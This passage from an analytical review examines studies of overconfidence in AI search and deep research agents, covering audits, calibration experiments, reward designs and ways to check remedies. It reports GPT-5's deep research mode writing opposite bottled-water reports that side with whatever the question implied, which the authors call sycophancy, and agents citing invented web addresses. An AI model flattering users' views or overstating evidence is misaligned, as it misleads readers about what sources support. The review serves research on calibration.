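Length also affects the other half of the rule, because an answer with at least one statement for each side is not one-sided, and a long answer has more chances to include both. If 98% of the relevant statements a system writes favour the user's side, 2% favour the other, and each statement is independent, an answer with 12 such statements would be one-sided 78% of the time and one with 142 only 6% of the time, although the slant is the same. Statements in real reports aren't independent, because a writer who has chosen a side tends to stick to it. GPT-5's reports were still one-sided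 more than half the time, which is a high rate for texts of this length.

Both effects make longer answers look less overconfident. GPT-5's deep research reports were about four times as long as its search answers, so the effects should have lowered their overconfidence rate, but it was hardly any lower. Length is a weaker explanation for Perplexity's result, because its average answer grew only from 18.8 statements in search mode to 30.1 in deep research mode.

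DeepTRACE also publishes the full spread of confidence scores only for the search engines. Readers can't tell whether most deep research answers scored 4, just under the cut-off, or hedged much more. If most scored 4, the wording had hardly changed.

### The two bottled-water reports

In DeepTRACE's two reports on banning bottled water, GPT-5's deep research mode took whichever side the question suggested, which the overconfidence rate can miss.

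The report against a bottled water ban, which Venkit and colleagues reproduce in part, has sections on the environment, public health and the economy. It states that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and that the number of plastic bottles entering the waste stream at one university rose by 8.5% after a ban because students bought other drinks instead. It also states that water systems serving about 21 million Americans violated health standards in 2015, and that campus shops could lose sales and cut student jobs. All of these claims support the case against a ban, and most have citations.

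Venkit and colleagues interpret this pair of reports as sycophancy, meaning that the system sides with whatever view the user seems to hold. The report against a ban states conclusions as well as reasons, for example that a ban "could undermine health" and that the environmental impact of bottled water, "while real, is relatively modest". This counts against the possible objection that the system only did what the user asked.

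The report might not count as overconfident under DeepTRACE's rule. It often uses "may" and "could", which could keep its confidence score at 4. Its section on the environment opens with the main reason for a ban, reducing plastic waste, before arguing against it. If the judge model counted that sentence as a statement for the other side, the report would not count as one-sided. The paper doesn't give the scores for either report.

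Wording a question both for and against a position tests overconfidence better than scoring one answer alone. If a system recommends opposite policies with equal firmness, depending only on the question's wording, at least one recommendation must be firmer than the evidence allows. An auditor can establish that without deciding which policy is right or how much confidence would be acceptable. DeepTRACE's debate questions come from a study that worded questions both ways, so part of the material for such a test may already exist. But DeepTRACE scores every answer separately and doesn't report how often a system changed sides.

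### Errors and gaps in the published figures

The paper contains several other inconsistencies. Most concern support and citations, so they don't directly change the overconfidence rates, but they matter for judging whether the deep research modes' wording suits their evidence.

GPT-5's deep research mode has the most suspicious figures. Venkit and colleagues describe it as close to ideal on several metrics. Its share of relevant statements, source necessity and citation thoroughness are all 87.5%, although they measure different things and there is no reason for them to match. Its rate of unsupported statements, 12.5%, also adds up to exactly 100% with its share of relevant statements. The same is true of only two other systems, GPT-5's search mode and ARI, a second research agent from You.com. If these are copying or calculation errors, readers can't tell from the paper how well the sources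 supported GPT-5's reports, and GPT-5's two modes, the closest pair in the audit, have no trustworthy support figures to go with their overconfidence rates.

Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text. Under the paper's thresholds, 50.3% is borderline and 40.3% is problematic.

Venkit and colleagues report 80,000 support checks, about a tenth of the 785,000 needed for GPT-5's deep research mode. ARI, which listed about 199 sources per answer, would have needed more than 2.3 million. But 80,000 looks too high for the 2024 study, where three search engines with short answers would have needed about 47,000.

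The number of products is also inconsistent. The paper describes nine systems and 2,727 answers, or 303 per system, but its tables have 11 columns. Eleven sets of 303 answers would total 3,333.

Overconfidence was low in every deep research mode with a published rate, but ARI has no published rate. The table lists 0% one-sided answers for it and "N/A" for overconfidence. Under the paper's rule, a system that never gives a one-sided answer has an overconfidence rate of zero, so "N/A" suggests that the team didn't score ARI's debate answers at all. The 0% may therefore stand for missing data. The 2025 preprint has no ARI column, and the text of the final version still gives 54.7% as the lowest one-sided rate among the deep research modes.

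The text also states that deep research agents improve balance. In the tables, the rate of one-sided answers fell for Perplexity and GPT-5 but rose for You.com and nearly doubled for Copilot.

### Later audits and newer products

There seems to be no audit from 2026 that repeats the comparison of overconfidence on newer products. The closest one compares the two kinds of system on whether their links are real. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined web addresses in existing answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They counted an address as invented if it led nowhere and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. (This will include some real pages that the archive never saved.)

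Deep research agents did worse overall, with 10.7% of addresses invented across two agents, compared with 4.8% across eight models with ordinary search. The comparison within Google's products is more informative because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran in both modes. With search, 4.8% of its addresses were invented, compared with 13.3% in deep research. The deep research reports also contained about 113 links each, compared with 16 in search answers, so a typical report had about 15 invented addresses and a typical search answer had fewer than one.

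OpenAI's deep research agent, by contrast, invented a smaller share of its addresses (3.5%) than the company's models with ordinary search (5.4% to 8.8%). Most of the agent's dead links led to pages that had once existed. The overall figure for deep research mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses. Rao and colleagues suspect that Gemini's agent combines the addresses of pages it has read into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's may be restricted to pages it has visited. They had no access to either system's design.

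The study doesn't measure wording, so it can't show whether either mode is overconfident. But a link to a page that never existed implies evidence that isn't there, and the effect of deep research on such links depended on the company. Results for DeepTRACE's four pairs are just as uneven.

The SmoothScore results from October 2026 cover newer products. Gemini Deep Research overstated its evidence more than any of the models with ordinary web search, contrary to what DeepTRACE's conclusion would suggest. But Singha Roy and colleagues didn't test any company's search and deep research modes on the same model, so the difference may come from Gemini rather than deep research.

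Several of the products DeepTRACE tested no longer exist in the same form. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Singha Roy and colleagues were already using GPT-5.6. Google has replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models* names as the basis of Gemini Deep Research. Bing Chat had become Copilot before DeepTRACE appeared. Perplexity and You.com can change the model behind a product without changing its name, so users today can't assume that the 2025 figures still apply. The search figures are probably a year older.

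## Why searching can raise confidence, and what lowers it

Commercial products differ in too many ways for an audit to isolate the effect of searching. With an open model, researchers can switch search on and off, ask for a confidence score each time and compare the results. *The Confidence Dichotomy*, posted in January 2026, reports such a test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. The model answered short factual questions in three ways: from memory, with a prompt that let it search, and with search after the researchers had trained it to use the tool. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers.

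| Set-up | Natural Questions: right answers | Natural Questions: confidence when wrong | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 15.5% | 0.879 | 18.7% | 0.859 |
| Search, prompt only | 34.3% | 0.901 | 22.4% | 0.911 |
| Search, after training | 43.1% | 0.948 | 27.4% | 0.967 |

Searching helped the model answer more questions correctly on both Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page. On both sets, it also made the model more confident in its wrong answers. The confidence figures cover only questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups.

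### A search nearly always returns something

The researchers attribute the rise in confidence to the feedback an agent gets from its tools. If an agent runs a faulty program it wrote, it often gets an error message. If it searches for the wrong thing, it still gets a page of results, and nothing in them shows that its answer is wrong. The results usually share words with the query, which the agent can mistake for evidence. It may also treat the search itself as due diligence and become more confident.

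The same model's results with a code interpreter, which runs programs, fit this explanation. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the model's confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.971 without the tool to 0.890 after training with it, while accuracy rose from 63.4% to 77.0%.

But the experiment didn't test the mechanism directly. The two tools were used on different kinds of question, so the contrast could partly reflect a difference between maths and trivia. On Natural Questions, letting the model search raised its confidence on wrong answers by 0.022, and training it to search added another 0.047. The reward ignored confidence, so a wrong answer given with 95% confidence was treated the same as one given with 20%. That can't fully explain the increase, because training lowered confidence when the tool was a code interpreter. A more direct test would change only the feedback, for example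 by having the search tool report when it had found nothing useful.

Older models already showed overconfidence about tools. In *SMARTCAL*, Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) asked GPT and Llama 3 models how sure they were of their choice of tool at each step. More than 90% of the stated confidence scores fell in ranges where confidence exceeded the accuracy of the answers.

### Why the overall gap may still have shrunk

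Confidence on wrong answers can rise without calibration getting worse. Suppose a system gets 20% of questions right without search and gives every answer 20% confidence. With search, it gets 80% right and gives every answer 80% confidence. The system is perfectly calibrated in both cases, even though its confidence on wrong answers rises from 20% to 80%.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* gives no overall calibration error for the model without search, but we can estimate how overconfident it was. Its average confidence was 0.879 on the Natural Questions items it got wrong in every set-up. If it was about as confident on the whole dataset, where its accuracy without search was 0.155, it was about 72 percentage points too confident. After search training, the calibration error was 0.528, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than that. So the model probably went from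 about 72 points too confident to at most 53. The gap without search could have been as small as 53 points only if average confidence was 68%, which is unlikely because the model could answer the remaining questions in at least one set-up.

By the same estimate, the gap on HotpotQA is 67 points without search and at most 70 with it, so it may not have changed. The two datasets differ because accuracy rose by 28 points on Natural Questions and by 9 on HotpotQA. When a model's confidence is already near the maximum, the gap depends mostly on its accuracy.

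Better search results can therefore shrink the gap without any change to the model. The trained 3-billion-parameter agent also answered SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. It got 34.8% right, with a calibration error of 0.610, when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 76.2% right when it searched the live web. With the live web, its average confidence could be at most 24 points above its accuracy, because confidence can't exceed 100%.

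The searching agent would give readers fewer wrong answers, but its confidence would not help them much in spotting those that remained. On Natural Questions, a right answer from the trained agent had higher confidence than a wrong one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Irrelevant and contradictory pages

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how low-quality search results affect confidence. They gave open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were off topic, on topic but uninformative, or supportive of a wrong answer.

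Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's calibration error averaged 0.09 across four question sets when the model saw only the correct passage. It rose to 0.14 with on-topic filler, 0.16 with irrelevant text and 0.49 with contradictory passages. Adding filler or irrelevant text raised average confidence in the two models and two question sets that the researchers plotted. This is the closest evidence that adding text can make a model more confident regardless of what the text contains.

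When passages contradicted each other, the models picked a side. They were wrong much more often than with the correct passage alone, but their average confidence stayed about the same.

The test was harsh because it gave the models two false passages and one true one, and few real searches return pages designed to mislead. It also used a single correct passage as the baseline instead of a search that returned nothing, so it shows that bad pages harm calibration but not that searching does. The four models' average calibration errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 when two ordinary search methods retrieved the passages from Wikipedia.

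### Results in favour of searching

Forecasting provides a test on questions whose answers don't yet exist. For Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, ten large models forecast the outcomes of 150 markets on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model made forecasts at five points in a market's life, with and without web search restricted to pages from before that date. The researchers compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price:

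skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score)

A positive skill score means the model beat the market. Search improved the overall skill of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59, though none beat the market overall. Search made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point.

The topic mattered more, as search helped every model with economic and sports questions but made seven of the ten worse at politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search (−0.005) and fell well behind with it (−0.484). More searching didn't always go with better forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 did best when it made four to seven searches and worse when it made 13 or more, but it may have searched more on harder questions.

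Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and with only 30 markets per topic, some of these differences could be chance. The results do show that search can improve stated probabilities on average, even though it sometimes makes them worse. They don't show whether search made the forecasts overconfident, because the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

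*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a stronger result in favour of search. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, labels many findings in its reports with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. The researchers removed the labels from 300 of these statements and asked models to guess them. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% correctly from memory and 89.3% with search. Its tendency to guess too high also fell by about half, from 0.066 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 3.

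The IPCC publishes its reports online with the labels at the ends of the sentences, so a model that searched for a statement could find the original and copy its label. The researchers report no check for this. The models were also judging how confident experts were, rather than judging their own answers. The result at least suggests that a model can pass on a source's certainty when the source states it plainly, but few web pages do.

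Deep research agents also reason at length between searches, and evidence conflicts on how longer reasoning affects confidence. Lacombe and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses were 6% too high with no written reasoning and 21.3% too high when it could use up to 384 tokens (words or parts of words) to reason. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' confidence instead became more accurate as they reasoned. The paper attributes the improvement to habits such as exploring alternatives and backtracking. Longer reasoning may therefore help only when the model uses it to question its first answer.

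### How little of the cited pages agents open

An agent can't report a source's limitations if it never saw them. In the SmoothScore study, Singha Roy and colleagues counted how many of the pages cited in each report the agent had opened. On the 65 questions of ResearcherBench, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%). In 45 reports it opened none of the cited pages and relied on search snippets, which were typically 585 characters long. A snippet that short may give a study's main finding but has little room for the conditions under which it held.

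Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 cited pages (2%), but this figure probably understates how much it read. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't tell how much text came with the search results and could count only the pages the model fetched in full with a separate tool. The counts for Luna and Sonnet 5 therefore measure different things and don't show that Sonnet 5 read less.

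Systems that opened more of the pages they cited didn't reliably draw more careful conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol opened 28% of its cited pages on the same questions but overstated its evidence about as much as Luna. QUEST, an open research agent, opened 74% and overstated more than either. When QUEST visits a page, a second model reads it and returns only an extract and a short summary chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal. If the goal is to confirm a finding, the extract may leave out the finding's limitations.

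### Rewarding honest confidence

One remedy is to include confidence in the training reward. A method from earlier work on models without tools uses the Brier score:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. The problem is that at zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one.

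This gives a model little reward for attempting hard questions. Suppose it has a 20% chance of answering one correctly. If it attempts an answer and states 20% confidence, it earns 0.04 on average. If it writes nonsense and states 0% confidence, it always earns 0. The difference is so small that training can push the model towards writing nonsense instead of attempting an answer.

The researchers behind *The Confidence Dichotomy* propose a margin-separated reward:

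right answer: 1 + a × [1 − (1 − confidence)²]

wrong answer: −b × confidence²

The weights a and b set how much confidence counts. With both set to 1, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Answer | Confidence | Brier reward | Margin-separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| Right | 50% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Right | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
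| Wrong | 100% | −1 | −1 |

Every right answer now scores at least one point more than any wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.24 on average if it answers and reports that chance as its confidence, six times as much as before.

The two weights need to be equal. If b is twice a, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 33% confidence, so the reward would train it to be underconfident.

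With equal weights, the new formula is the Brier reward with extra credit for right answers. The researchers also tried cutting the Brier penalty to a third, which also separates right answers from wrong ones. Setting a and b to 0.5 in the new formula gives this reduced-penalty version multiplied by 1.5. On Natural Questions, the reduced-penalty version did almost as well as the margin-separated reward for the two smaller models, so the extra credit probably matters more than the particular formula.

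The team trained models with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters. These are their results on Natural Questions, with accuracy first and calibration error second:

| Model | Reward for correctness only | Brier reward | Margin-separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1%, 0.528 | 22.3%, 0.091 | 45.5%, 0.303 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7%, 0.452 | 28.5%, 0.115 | 45.5%, 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1%, 0.363 | 65.2%, 0.221 | 69.3%, 0.238 |

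The plain Brier reward gave the two smaller models excellent calibration, but they got many fewer answers right. The margin-separated reward maintained or improved accuracy and cut calibration error by between a third and nearly a half. The gains also held on SimpleQA Verified, which the models hadn't trained on. The 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error there fell from 0.610 to 0.192.

An error of 0.24 to 0.30 on Natural Questions is still large. The models are also small by commercial standards, and the method depends on short answers that a program can mark right or wrong. For research reports, a developer would have to reward something else, such as support from sources, and the model would then learn to match its confidence to what the judge accepts.

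### Teaching a model to assess what it retrieved

Liu and colleagues instead trained models to assess the retrieved passages before answering. The model first outputs whether each passage could answer the question, then whether the passages agree, and finally an answer and a confidence. The training examples came from the models themselves. For each question, a model generated 16 responses, and the researchers discarded those that misjudged the passages. From the rest, they kept the one whose confidence best matched whether its answer was right, which left about 2,000 examples.

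Averaged over four models and four question sets, this training reduced calibration error from 0.41 to 0.30. Training on the same answers and confidence scores without the assessments left it at 0.41, so learning to produce lower numbers wasn't enough. Prompting the models with the rules, without training, reduced it to 0.35, about half the improvement. With passages from one of the ordinary search methods, training reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.30.

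Under one of the rules, the model should set conflicting passages aside and rely on what it already knows. This guards against planted falsehoods, but it is questionable for AI search, which people often use because the model's knowledge is missing or out of date. For a research report, it would be more useful to describe the disagreement and say which source is stronger.

### Full documents and calibration instructions

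The most relevant test for deep research reports needs no training. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions under different conditions. In some, they gave the model the full text of every page its original report had cited and turned off web search. In some, they prompted it to state the conditions under which a result held, point out disagreements between sources, and say when the sources didn't support a conclusion. The same prompt told it not to combine findings into a stronger conclusion or use conclusive language that the sources didn't clearly warrant.

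The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially smoothed, meaning that they scored 3 or more on SmoothScore's five-point scale.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the material smoothing in both models' reports. Either change alone did much less, especially for Luna. This makes sense because a model can't state a study's conditions if it has read only a snippet, and it may still leave them out after reading the whole study unless asked to include them.

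However, the instructions closely match what SmoothScore penalises, so some improvement was likely by design. The measure also doesn't penalise conclusions that are too weak. In one example, Luna recommended the same layered approach to sharing medical data in both versions of a report. The new version added that the documents didn't show this would eliminate the technical or legal barriers, and the score improved from 3 to 1. That caveat is fair and useful, but SmoothScore wouldn't have penalised a needless one either.

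Another example is harder to judge. Luna's original report on how AI models can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks concluded that protection for old knowledge should be flexible, never permanent. This conclusion scored 4 because the sources included successful permanent methods. The new report concluded that models should protect old knowledge, and listed both flexible and permanent methods. This conclusion scored 1. It is better supported, but it no longer helps a reader choose between the two kinds of method.

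Reading everything also uses many tokens. In a related test, the cited documents came to about 117,000 tokens per report for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5, while the evidence SmoothScore's two agents had extracted from them came to 11,000 and 65,000. When the models revised their reports using only this evidence, their scores on an expert-written quality rubric rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, slightly more than with the full documents. The test didn't measure smoothing, but it suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit by giving the writing model a list of objections.

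### An agent that attaches confidence to its claims

A report can also show a confidence score beside each claim. In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues presented an agent that produces such reports. GPT-4o plans and writes the report, while a separate search model supplies the evidence and the scores, updating the scores as it searches and reads.

The paper includes a log for a question about the investor Duan Yongping's principles. The first search returned a snippet with three of them: don't short stocks, don't borrow money and don't touch what you don't understand. The model's confidence was then 3. It opened the page, which returned the same sentence, and its confidence rose to 8. Two later page readings also returned only text already in the search results, and confidence rose from 5 to 6 and from 4 to 7. Unless the researchers shortened the pages for printing, rereading the same text raised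 the model's confidence each time.

The finished report compares Duan with Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. It gives a confidence score of 8 to the claim that Duan avoids borrowing and short-selling, and a 3 to the claim that Buffett bought Coca-Cola shares. The paper counts scores above 6 as high and below 4 as low, but it describes the Coca-Cola claim as a typical high-confidence claim, so either the description or the scores are wrong.

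The tests by Yuan and colleagues don't show whether claims scored 8 in a report are right more often than claims scored 3. They measured the search model's calibration on research questions and gave it a set of hard science questions, of which it answered 61.6% correctly. They also had the finished reports graded for quality on DeepResearch Bench, where the agent came 12th of 20 systems and below all seven commercial deep research agents. The abstract says the method increases users' trust, but more trust would be harmful if the scores were wrong.

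An auditor could test the scores by sampling perhaps 100 claims at each score level from many reports and having people check them without seeing the scores. If claims scored 3 held up as often as claims scored 8, the scores would not help readers judge which claims are more likely to be correct.

### Checking that a remedy did more than add hedges

A remedy can lower average confidence just by adding "may" everywhere. In the invented report of 40 statements, 30 are confident, and 12 of those 30 lack support. Suppose two remedies each hedge ten of the confident statements. One chooses them at random, and four of its ten lack support. The other targets weak claims, and eight of its ten lack support. To keep the comparison fair, the judge checks support with every hedge removed.

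| Measure | Before | Random hedges | Targeted hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus share supported | 27.5 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Confident statements that lack support | 12 of 30 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Supported statements that are hedged | 4 of 22 (18%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

In the first and last rows, a confident statement counts as 90% and a hedged one as 60%. The average gap improves equally whether the hedges are random or well placed, so it can't distinguish the two. The share of confident statements that lack support can distinguish them, because random hedging leaves that share unchanged on average. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates supported statements from unsupported ones, also improves only when the hedges are well placed.

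The same reasoning applies to numerical confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* compares its training with temperature scaling, a formula that moves all scores towards the middle. Scaling reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error on Natural Questions only from 0.528 to 0.500. But the paper set the strength of the scaling in advance instead of fitting it to the data, which made scaling easy to beat. Giving every answer 43% confidence would have brought the error to about zero. The better evidence for the training is that it raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699, which scaling alone can't do.

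An auditor also has to check how the remedy changed the answers. With the plain Brier reward, the same model's AUROC reached 0.941, but it gave about half as many right answers. Shen and colleagues found a more extreme case. On questions about obscure subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a calibration error of 0.010 because it declined to answer most of them, and it got 6% right. Their remedy raised its accuracy to 13% but also raised its calibration error to 0.087, so someone looking only at calibration error would think the remedy had failed. For reports, the equivalent check is to count the conclusions before and after. In the rewriting experiment, documents and instructions together reduced the number of conclusions by about a tenth, from 416 to 378 for Luna and from 407 to 367 for Sonnet 5, too little to explain the fall in smoothing.

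The test should also include questions where strong evidence points one way, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. A remedy that improves calibration should leave those answers firm. The judge should be able to mark a conclusion as too weak. It should also come from a different company than the model under test and use a rubric that doesn't repeat the remedy's instructions.
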